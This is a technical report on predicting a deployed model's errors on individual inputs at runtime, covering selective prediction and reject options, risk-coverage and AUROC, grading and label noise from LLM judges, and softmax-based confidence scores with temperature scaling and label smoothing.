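# Predicting a deployed model's errors on individual inputs at runtime

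## What runtime error prediction is and how it differs from offline testing

Runtime error prediction means estimating how likely a deployed machine-learning model is to be wrong on each input it processes. The estimate comes while the system is in use, when nobody yet knows the right answer, and early enough for someone to withhold the model's answer, check it or try again. The idea goes back to the cheque-reading machines of the 1950s. Researchers have since worked on it under several names, including classification with a reject option, selective prediction and uncertainty quantification. Here, an error predictor is any procedure that gives each input (or each input together with the model's answer) a score for how likely the model is to be wrong.

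A model that is 95% accurate and handles 10,000 requests a day makes about 500 errors a day, but the operator cannot tell from the accuracy figure which answers are wrong. If an error predictor flags 10% of the answers and catches 80% of the errors, 400 of the 1,000 flagged answers are wrong. The other 9,000 contain 100 errors, so their error rate is 1.1% rather than 5%. Flagging 1,000 answers at random would catch only about 50 errors and leave the error rate among the rest at 5%, so the improvement comes entirely from the predictor's ability to pick out answers that are likely to be wrong.

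Withholding the flagged answers also withholds the 600 correct ones among them. C. K. Chow, the engineer who founded the theory, observed that rejecting one more answer seldom prevents one whole error. His two main papers are reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Under the best possible rule, with n classes, an extra rejection removes at most 1 − 1/n of an error. In a yes-or-no task that is at most half an error, because if a yes were more likely wrong than right, the system should have answered no. The first rejections prevent the most errors, and each further cut in the error rate requires rejecting more correct answers than the last.

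### The formal frame

A model f takes an input x and returns an answer f(x). The error indicator e(x) is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. An error predictor outputs an error score s(x), where a higher score means the answer is more likely to be wrong, and the operator picks a threshold τ. The selection function g(x) is 1 when s(x) is below τ and 0 otherwise. The pair (f, g) is a selective predictor, which returns f(x) when g(x) = 1 and abstains when g(x) = 0.

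Two quantities describe how such a pair performs, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) defined both in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Coverage is the fraction of inputs on which the system answers, or E[g(x)], where E stands for the average over the inputs the system meets. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers that get through:

selective risk = E[e(x) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

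In the worked case, coverage is 0.9, so 9,000 of the 10,000 requests go unflagged. Of those, 100 have wrong answers, which gives the 1.1% error rate. Varying the threshold produces a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate at each level of coverage. A perfect error predictor would flag exactly the 500 wrong answers, leaving 95% coverage with no errors.

Much of the literature, including Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), uses a confidence score, where high means probably right, and accepts answers above a threshold. Reversing the sign turns this into an error score without changing the method. Geifman and El-Yaniv also point out that selective prediction only requires the score to rank inputs correctly. Its actual values don't matter, because the operator can set the threshold wherever errors begin.

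AUROC is the standard measure of how well an error score ranks wrong answers above right ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Calibration is a different property. Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right, so answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

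A predictor can be well calibrated without being able to sort right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. One that attached "5% likely to be wrong" to every one of the 10,000 requests would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because every request would get the same score. Researchers usually find something closer to the reverse case in practice. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) scored each of an image classifier's answers by the probability the classifier gave its chosen class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC was 0.93 because right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. Yet the wrong answers still had an average probability of 80%, which an operator could easily take for a sign of safety.

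### What an average leaves out

An offline test measures how often a model is wrong on average. An evaluator runs the model on thousands of questions, counts the errors and reports a single figure, such as 95% accuracy. This figure is the right one for deciding whether to deploy the model or which of two models to buy. It is of little help to a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer, because the same 95% covers both easy requests and requests the model has almost no chance of getting right.

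An evaluator testing offline also has the correct answers, which are not available at runtime. If they were, there would be no reason to run the model. An error predictor must therefore rely on indirect evidence from the input, the model's internal state, its answer, or further answers to the same input. Most of the research is a search for indirect evidence that tracks correctness closely enough to be useful.

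Runtime error prediction also differs from offline testing in timing. An offline test takes place before the model is used, can run for a week, and informs one decision. A runtime error score has to arrive with every request, within the delay and cost the application can tolerate, and it informs thousands of small decisions a day. A signal that requires running the model twenty times may predict errors very well but be too expensive to use on every request.

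Offline testing and runtime prediction also cover different inputs. A test set is fixed once it is collected, while what users ask and which answers are correct both change over time. An error predictor assesses each live input, but its threshold was chosen on a calibration set (labelled cases held back from training), which becomes outdated just as a test set does. Runtime prediction depends on offline testing and cannot replace it, because someone has to measure the error predictor's quality on labelled data before relying on it.

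*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) bases a research programme on this contrast. It argues that general-purpose systems can no longer be fully verified and that average performance is not enough, so the practical goal is to predict where a system will succeed. Its main example is six imaginary self-driving systems tested on roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. All six succeed 62.5% of the time, so they would look identical on a test report. One fails mostly as roads get more winding, and a simple function of that variable predicts its performance well. For two others, no simple function of bends and fog fits, and there may be no pattern to find.

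A system with lower average performance can even be the safer one. In *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for error predictors, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) describe two driving systems. The first always detects pedestrians by day but fails often, and predictably, at night. The second performs better overall but fails at random. They prefer the first. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose a fifth of all trips take place at night and the first system fails on 30% of those, or 6% of all trips, while the second fails on 3% of trips at any hour. If a human drives at night, the first system covers the other 80% of trips with no failures. Handing a human a fifth, or even half, of the second system's trips leaves its failure rate at 3% on the rest, because nothing indicates which trips will fail.

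This conclusion holds only if someone is available to drive at night and 80% coverage is useful. Predictability alone is a worthless goal, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. For that reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues score each model jointly with its error predictor. Still, the example shows that models should be compared by their selective risk at an acceptable coverage, and that accuracy on a test set does not determine that risk.

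### Two neighbouring tasks

Error prediction differs from out-of-distribution detection, which identifies inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. The two are often confused because the same score frequently serves for both. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated them as separate problems. A model can be wrong on an ordinary input and right on an unfamiliar one. In one of their experiments, they trained a part-of-speech tagger on *Wall Street Journal* text and used the probability of its chosen tag as the score. This score separated the tagger's right tags from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96. It separated newswire from blog text with an AUROC of only 0.61, little better than guessing, because the blogs were close to newswire in style. An operator who wants to stop wrong answers should therefore test how well a candidate score identifies wrong answers, rather than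 assume that a good novelty detector will do so.

Runtime error prediction also differs from monitoring for drift in average performance. One example of such monitoring is the suitability filter, which Rabanser developed with Pouget and others and summarises in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). It uses a statistical test to compare signals from the model's outputs on the original test data with those on unlabelled data from users, and raises an alarm if accuracy appears to have dropped by more than an acceptable margin. In the worked case, such a monitor might show that errors have risen from 500 to 900 a day. The operator would then know to retrain or withdraw the model, but not which 900 answers to stop.

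### Ambiguity and novelty

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two broad reasons to reject an input. The two reasons call for different scores.

Ambiguity rejection deals with regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, even though its training data included many similar cases. Sometimes the relation is not deterministic. For example, two patients may have identical test results although only one of them is ill, perhaps because the record lacks the measurement that would tell them apart. In other cases the model cannot represent the relation, as when a straight line has to separate two classes whose true boundary is curved. More training data of the same sort solves neither problem. A different measurement might solve the first, and a more flexible model might solve the second, though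 it would need more computation and be more likely to overfit.

Novelty rejection means declining to make predictions on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Such inputs arise because no training set covers every situation, sensors break, conditions change, and attackers craft misleading inputs. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) give the example of a medical system that declines to make predictions for patients younger than those it was trained on.

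An ambiguous input lies close to the boundary between two answers, and a novel one lies far from the training examples. An input can easily be far from both the boundary and the training examples. A score based on closeness to the boundary will then indicate high confidence, although the model has no basis for its answer. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Most deployed systems need to guard against both ambiguity and novelty. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe recent attempts to cover both with a single criterion, but there are still few of these.

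### Before the answer or after it

An error predictor can run before or after the model answers. The timing affects what resources the predictor needs and what evidence it can use. For language models, the options depend on how the model produces text.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. Each token in the answer therefore has a token probability. The model computes these probabilities by passing the text through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers these layers produce are its activations.

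An assessor is a separate model that predicts from the input alone whether another model will succeed. Before the main model generates an answer, a system can use this prediction to redirect requests that are likely to fail, and a persuasive wrong answer cannot affect the prediction. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the simplest version as a filter placed in front of the model that shares no information with it. Such a filter works with any model, but it has no access to the model's particular mistakes, so in practice designers use it mainly to detect novel inputs. Training the assessor on a record of the model's successes and failures removes much of this limitation. However, a language model picks tokens partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and a score computed from the question alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

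A verifier is a separate model or program that judges whether an answer is right after the model has produced it. It has more information than a predictor that runs before the answer, and it can catch a mistake in one particular answer to an easy question. However, the operator has to run both the model and the verifier, and the user has to wait for both.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations to predict whether the answer is right. It can make this prediction as soon as the model has processed the question, before the first token of the answer appears. Under PredictaBoard's rules, an entrant may use activations on the input but no part of the output.

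### From cheque readers to language models

Chow published the first paper in this area in 1957, while at the Burroughs Corporation. The task was to read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, and the system computed one output for every possible character and another for rejection. Worn print and electrical noise made some signals ambiguous. Chow argued that a machine should reject those, because designers had most to fear from undetected errors. He derived the best rule for given penalties on errors and rejections.

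His second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the full tradeoff between the error and rejection rates. The best rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. More surprisingly, an engineer can calculate the error rate solely from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold, without identifying any errors. This holds only if the probabilities are the true ones. A modern neural network's output probabilities are not guaranteed to be, and much of the later work tries to deal with this.

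For four decades, researchers mostly fitted reject options to one type of model after another. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what any method could achieve. They showed that a system can guarantee zero errors and still answer most inputs if the data is noise-free, one of a finite list of candidate rules is exactly right, and there is enough training data. The system answers only where all the candidates that fit the data agree. If the list is infinite, even a simple linear classifier can, for some distributions, guarantee zero errors only by rejecting every input, so zero risk is a poor target in general.

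In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed predicting a deep neural network's errors from the probability it assigns to its chosen class. This simple score became a common baseline across vision, language and speech. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still nontrivial to surpass. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv put a threshold on the same score, with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the inputs, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five.

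Errors are harder to predict for language models than for classifiers. A classifier picks from a fixed list, so the probability it gives its choice might serve as an estimate of the chance that the choice is right. A language model can phrase the same correct answer in many ways and spread its token probabilities over all of them, so a correct answer can have a low probability in any one phrasing. People don't predict these errors well either. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a test by Carlini in which humans barely beat random guessing when predicting whether GPT-4 would answer correctly.

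Researchers use several kinds of signal to predict errors. Some methods still start from token probabilities. Others ask the model to state, in words or numbers, how confident it is that its answer is right. A third group asks the same question repeatedly and computes semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Probes add evidence from the model's activations, and assessors add evidence from its past performance. These signals carry partly different information. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Pawitan and Holmes, who compared ways of extracting confidence from language models and found that they correlated poorly with each other and only partly indicated correctness.

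## Deciding what counts as an error and collecting labelled cases

To obtain the error indicator e(x), a person or a program has to mark a set of past answers right or wrong. An error predictor trained or tuned on these labels reproduces their mistakes. If the grader wrongly rejects long answers, the predictor will learn to flag long answers.

### Ways of grading an answer

Grading a classifier only requires comparing its chosen class with the recorded one. A few language-model tasks are nearly as simple to grade, because a program can run generated code against a set of tests or check a mathematical result symbolically. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) recommends such tasks for comparing error predictors because the check has no settings to adjust and gives the same result every time. However, tests can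 miss errors, as when a function that crashes on an empty list passes because no test includes one.

Open questions are harder to grade because a right answer can take many forms. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it matches an entry on a list of reference answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared this method with human judgments on 141 answers to general-knowledge questions. Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, but it rejected 48 of the 115 right ones, or 42%. Some of the rejected right answers were paraphrases, some were missing from an incomplete list, and sometimes the reference was partly wrong. Accepting any answer that contained a reference answer cut the false rejections to 19 but let through two wrong answers.

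Other graders measure word overlap. ROUGE-L, which was designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Its usual score is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer and the share of the reference that the sequence covers. Researchers count an answer as right if the score passes a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the shared sequence covers the whole reference but only one of the answer's six words. The score is 0.29, so the correct answer fails at a threshold of 0.3. The wrong answer "The Battle of Bosworth" scores 0.75 against the reference "The Battle of Hastings" and passes at either threshold.

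Many researchers now use a language model as a judge, which reads the question, the references and the answer and outputs a verdict. In a larger test, Feng and colleagues graded 998 answers from five systems and had people check the facts in 400 of them. Scores in the table range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst).

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
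| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Word overlap | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Answer contains a reference | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Judge with references only | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Judge with references and retrieved facts | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The last row is the paper's own grader, which searches for evidence using only the question, so the answer being graded cannot influence the evidence it finds. A judge given only the references tends to reject correct answers that the references omit.

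Human graders also disagree. In *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, 84 of 925 answers needed a third expert to settle the grade, and a language-model judge matched the experts' consensus 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On 400 short answers, *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports an overall kappa of at least 0.93, both between two people and between each person and a language-model judge. Longer answers are harder to grade consistently. Although *BLUEX v2* (2026) breaks the grading of open exam answers into yes-or-no criteria, kappa was 0.82 between two people and only 0.64 to 0.69 between each person and the language-model judge.

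A judge with moderate error rates can produce very poor labels when the model it grades is rarely wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Suppose it grades 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. It marks 350 of the wrong answers as wrong, along with 950 right ones. The model's measured accuracy is then 87% instead of 95%, and nearly three quarters of the answers marked wrong are right.

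If people label a sample to estimate the judge's two error rates, a standard formula recovers the true average:

true accuracy = (share marked right + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge catches and q₁ is the share of right answers it accepts. In the example, (0.87 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) gives 0.95. The two rates can differ from model to model, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same correction for different models can reverse a comparison between them. The formula corrects only the average, so someone has to recheck the 1,300 answers marked wrong to find the 350 that really are.

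### Abstentions and partly right answers

Researchers differ on whether to count a reply of "I don't know" as an error, since it doesn't answer the question but doesn't mislead anyone either. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors (error predictors for false statements by language models), counts such replies as errors. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels them separately and excludes them from the score.

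Counting replies that express uncertainty as errors inflates the scores of many error predictors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested seven uncertainty-based detectors in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* The average score was 0.61 for replies that expressed uncertainty, 0.54 for confident errors that persisted however the question was worded, and 0.43 for confident errors that some rewording corrected. A detector can therefore raise its score by flagging replies that already warn the user. In selective prediction, it is more consistent to treat the model's own abstentions as unanswered inputs, which lower coverage but don't count towards selective risk.

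Partly right answers need a grading rule before grading starts, because the rule can change the error rate considerably. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) graded the same answers with a language-model judge and with AlignScore, a stricter model trained to check factual agreement. The judge accepted "2001" where the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year", but AlignScore did not. On one question set, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 53% by the judge and 33% by AlignScore.

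A grader can also give partial credit. When retrieved facts don't establish whether an answer is correct, Feng and colleagues' grader gives 0.85 to an answer that is less specific than the reference and 0.6 to one that supplies only some of the requested items. Selective risk can still be computed if e(x) takes values between 0 and 1, and it becomes the average loss per accepted answer. AUROC requires a cut-off between right and wrong answers, which should reflect how much a mistake harms the user.

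### How wrong labels mislead

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derived the effect of grading errors on AUROC. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the grading errors are unrelated to the error score, their result simplifies to:

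measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Suppose a grader flips 10% of the labels at random. If half the answers are wrong, an error predictor with a true AUROC of 0.90 will appear to score 0.82. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, it will appear to score 0.63, because about two thirds of the answers labelled wrong are actually correct. Random flips make every predictor look worse, but with enough data they don't change how the predictors rank.

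Grading errors can change the ranking when they share a cause with the error score, and answer length is the best-documented such cause. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer, and an error score based on it tends to rise. Grading by word overlap also penalises long answers, as the Paris example shows. A long, correct answer then gets both a high error score and a label of "wrong", which counts as a correct prediction.

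Santilli and colleagues compared eight error predictors under seven grading methods, on four models and four question sets. Answer length alone was a competitive predictor when they graded by word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. They also had four people label each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges' grades matched those labels most closely. But they warn that using the same model both to judge answers and as part of the error predictor could create a new shared bias.

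In August 2025, *The Illusion of Progress* measured how much labelling errors by word overlap had inflated the scores of published detection methods. It tested six detectors on answers from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to three sets of questions. The answers and error scores stayed the same while the labels changed from ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure, with a threshold of 0.3 to the verdicts of a language-model judge. The largest drop was for perplexity, a score that is high when an answer's tokens had low probabilities on average. On Mistral's answers to real search queries, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides by the new value, but relative to the old value the drop is 31%. Perplexity therefore lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

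Other changes were smaller. On Mistral's answers, all six detectors did worse on average under the judge, with semantic entropy falling from 0.782 to 0.712. On Llama's answers, three of the six did better under the judge, so word overlap did not inflate every method's score.

Answer length may still carry some real information about errors. Under the judge's labels, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. This conflicts with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length came last. Counting refusals as errors may explain part of the difference, since a refusal is usually longer than a two-word answer. Anyone testing an error predictor should also report the AUROC of length alone.

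A researcher can also make a method look better by choosing the grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested a method that scores each answer by its least probable token. It ranked in the top three in 12.5% of their comparisons when they averaged several judges, and in 50% when they picked the most favourable grader. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the variation in measured performance.

Bad labels can also lead an operator to deploy the wrong system. Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose among ways of converting a model's stated confidence into a probability of being right. They measured the results by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the 0-or-1 outcome. The chosen conversions scored 0.239 better than the raw stated confidence under exact match, but 0.103 worse under human labels. When the system accepted only answers with a probability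 of at least 0.8, the conversions let through 57 fewer right answers per 100 than the raw confidence did and stopped only 8 more wrong ones. When the test was repeated on new questions, the gap under human labels shrank to 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero. Counting abstentions as failures raised it to 0.051, which was distinguishable from zero.

### Questions with more than one defensible answer

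A model asked to name an animal that lives in the desert may give a different answer each time, and all of them may be right. If it chooses among N valid answers with equal probability, each has a probability of 1/N. An error score defined as the negative logarithm of that probability equals log N, so it rises with the number of valid answers even though the chance of an error is zero. This uncertainty comes from the question, so it is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

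*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures the effect with 539 questions, each in three versions. One version has a single valid answer, one has several, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. The study tested 16 error predictors on five models and scored them by prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting the wrong ones first. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on those with several valid answers. The score for stated confidence fell further, from 0.611 to 0.262.

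For unclear questions, the error scores were instead too low, because the models almost never asked for clarification and consistently answered according to one reading. The study counts any such answer as an error, even if it happens to be correct.

In June 2026, Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether information about ambiguity improves error prediction. They computed six uncertainty measures on answers from five language models to three sets of questions. Their baseline was a small neural network that converts one or more of these measures into an error score. They then trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a question is ambiguous, and used that estimate to blend two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones.

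The table gives the prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-14B. More than half of the questions in AmbigQA have several readings, while the trivia questions in TriviaQA are mostly unambiguous.

| Question set and measures | Baseline | With predicted ambiguity | With reference ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
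| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The gains are large for semantic entropy alone and small once the predictor has all six measures. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from ambiguity. For semantic entropy, the reference labels help much less than the classifier's guesses, but they should help at least as much if ambiguity explained the whole gain. The classifier probably also passes on information about errors. For these two sets, the researchers chose their settings on the same data they used for the reported scores, which they acknowledge may make the scores too optimistic.

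The third set consists of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence. Both yes and no counted as right for every ambiguous question, so the ambiguity labels revealed which answers were right. The very high scores on that set, up to 0.986, are therefore weak evidence about error prediction elsewhere.

Operators collecting labels should record every acceptable answer and mark unclear questions separately. They should also specify in the grading rule whether the right response to an unclear question is to answer it or to ask for clarification.

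### Splitting the data and sampling live traffic

An operator needs a training set to fit the error predictor, a separate calibration set to choose its threshold, and a separate test set to measure the finished system once. A threshold chosen because it let through few errors on particular cases will look better on those cases than on new ones. In their first experiment, Feng and colleagues used 107 questions to fit the conversions, 48 to choose among them and 90 to test the choice, and they finalised all predictions before people labelled the test answers. All answers to the same question should go into the same set. Otherwise, the predictor can score well by recognising questions it has already seen.

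The cases should come from live traffic because an error predictor's performance depends on the mix of questions. In *The Illusion of Progress*, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.789 on Llama's answers to trivia questions and 0.687 on another question set, with the same model and judge. The sample should be random and include answers the system would withhold. Collecting only user complaints would miss the wrong answers that users believed.

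When errors are rare, most of the effort of labelling a random sample goes to right answers. An operator can instead label every suspicious case and a random share of the rest, then weight the results. Feng and colleagues labelled all 167 answers on which their grader disagreed with another judge, and 233 of the other 831. They counted each of the 233 as about 3.6 answers (831/233) so that the weighted sample still represented the full set.

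### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an operator checks n accepted answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate among accepted answers is r, and the cases are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The operator therefore needs about 300 accepted answers without an error to show that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. At 90% coverage, the operator has to sample about 333 requests to get 300 accepted answers. If one accepted answer is wrong, the operator needs about 475 to show that the rate is below 1%, by the same kind of confidence bound.

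The rule requires a random sample of accepted answers, a threshold that the operator fixed beforehand, and correct labels. If the grader misses 30% of wrong answers, 300 answers with no marked errors only show that the true error rate is below about 1.4%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 430. A grader that rejects 10% of right answers would mark about 30 errors among 300 correct answers, so a person has to check each marked error before the operator can use the rule.

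## Using the model's own output probabilities

Once an operator has labelled cases to test on, the error score that takes the least computation to try is the probability a model assigns to its own answer, because a classifier already computes it for every input. Researchers have struggled to find more elaborate scores that consistently beat it.

### From logits to error scores

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, its logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by their sum so that they add up to 1:

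p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit for class k, and K is the number of classes. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and its logits for one photograph are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to about 11.21. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox, so the classifier predicts "cat".

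The simplest error score is 1 minus the largest probability, which is 0.34 here. Another uses the margin, the difference between the two largest probabilities. The margin is 0.42, so 1 minus the margin gives an error score of 0.58. Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K)

The entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. With three classes, its maximum is 1.10, when all three are equally likely. For this photograph it is 0.85.

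These scores always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but with three or more their rankings can differ, as they do for the following photographs.

| Photograph | Probabilities | 1 − largest | 1 − margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| C | 0.45, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.07 |

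Photograph A looks the riskiest by margin and the safest by entropy. If the probabilities were true, the chance of an error would be 1 minus the largest probability, so C would be the riskiest. This is why Chow's best rule uses the largest probability. A real network's probabilities are estimates, so another score could in principle rank errors better. In practice the choice seems to matter little, since Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that other softmax-based scores behaved much like the largest probability.

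### Why overconfident probabilities can still rank errors

Selective prediction depends on the order of the scores, so probabilities that are far too high can still be useful. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) illustrates this with two imaginary classifiers that give the same answers to 10,000 inputs. The calibrated one outputs the true probability p that its answer is right, which varies evenly between 0 and 1. The overconfident one outputs 0.9 + 0.1p, which keeps the scores in the same order but never falls below 90%, although only half its answers are right.

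The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. It was 0.02 for the calibrated classifier and 0.45 for the overconfident one, but both had an AUROC of 0.82. Rejecting answers below 60% confidence on the calibrated classifier has the same effect as rejecting those below 96% on the overconfident one.

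Temperature scaling is the most common way to correct overconfidence. It divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. The operator picks the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled cases. With T = 2, the logits of the first photograph become 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05, and the probability of "cat" falls from 0.66 to 0.50. The chosen class never changes, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order.

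Temperature scaling has no effect on error detection when there are two classes. Bernhardt and colleagues state this without limiting it to two classes, but with more classes, scaling can change the order of the inputs. At T = 2, the largest probability is 0.47 for photograph A and 0.42 for photograph B, so B is now the more suspicious. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that this reordering can help slightly but can't add information that the logits lack.

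They tested this with three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each network, they measured how far its accuracy at each coverage fell below what a perfect ranking of its answers would achieve. In the worked case at the start of the report, a perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy at 90% coverage and the actual accuracy was 98.9%, a gap of 1.1 percentage points. Temperature scaling improved calibration for all three networks but barely changed their gaps.

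Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning divides the confidence scale into intervals and gives every answer in an interval the same value. The operator can then no longer tell which of those answers are the riskiest, and has to choose at random when rejecting only some of them. An operator who needs calibrated probabilities, for instance to show to users, can compute them separately and use the original score to decide what to reject.

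### How label smoothing damages the score

A developer can also damage the ranking during training while making the classifier more accurate. Label smoothing, a common technique against overfitting, can have this effect. Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing takes a small share α of the target from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With α = 0.1 and three classes, the targets become about 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03.

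This seems harmless, since it lowers the target for every training example in the same way. Xia and colleagues explain the damage by looking at how training changes the logits. At each step, training moves a logit up or down in proportion to the difference between the target and the current probability. Smoothing lowers the target, which adds a downward push on the logit of the chosen class:

extra push = α × (probability that the chosen class is right − 1/K)

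With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the downward push from smoothing is about 0.09 for an answer that is 90% likely to be right and 0.04 for one that is 40% likely to be right, so smoothing lowers confidence more for probably right answers than for probably wrong ones. This would not change the ranking if the model fitted all its data equally well. But some wrong answers start with as much confidence as right ones, and after smoothing they can have more.

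Xia and colleagues trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and a third network that labels each pixel of a street scene. They changed only the smoothing strength, α. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate at high coverage but increased it at low coverage, and stronger smoothing did more damage. When they required a selective risk of 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed model had to reject nearly all its inputs. In a test that mixed photographs with sketches, the most confident 10% of answers contained 168 errors without smoothing and 470 with α = 0.1.

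Many ready-made ImageNet models were trained with label smoothing, and this isn't always documented. In earlier comparisons, some of the most accurate models were surprisingly poor at selective classification. Xia and colleagues found that many of these had been trained with label smoothing. An operator who chooses between models by accuracy alone may therefore pick one whose confidence predicts its errors poorly.

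Logit normalisation can repair much of the damage without retraining. It subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides the results by a measure of their overall size, and uses the largest result as the confidence score. In smoothed models, wrong answers tend to have a higher top logit than right answers with the same softmax probability, and normalisation offsets this by lowering the confidence of answers with a high top logit. It greatly improved the smoothed models but did little for the others, so an operator should compare the normalised score with the softmax probability on labelled cases before choosing one.

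### Combining several predictions

Logit normalisation uses the output of a single run. Other methods collect several predictions for each input, because a small change in a network's training or weights may change an uncertain prediction.

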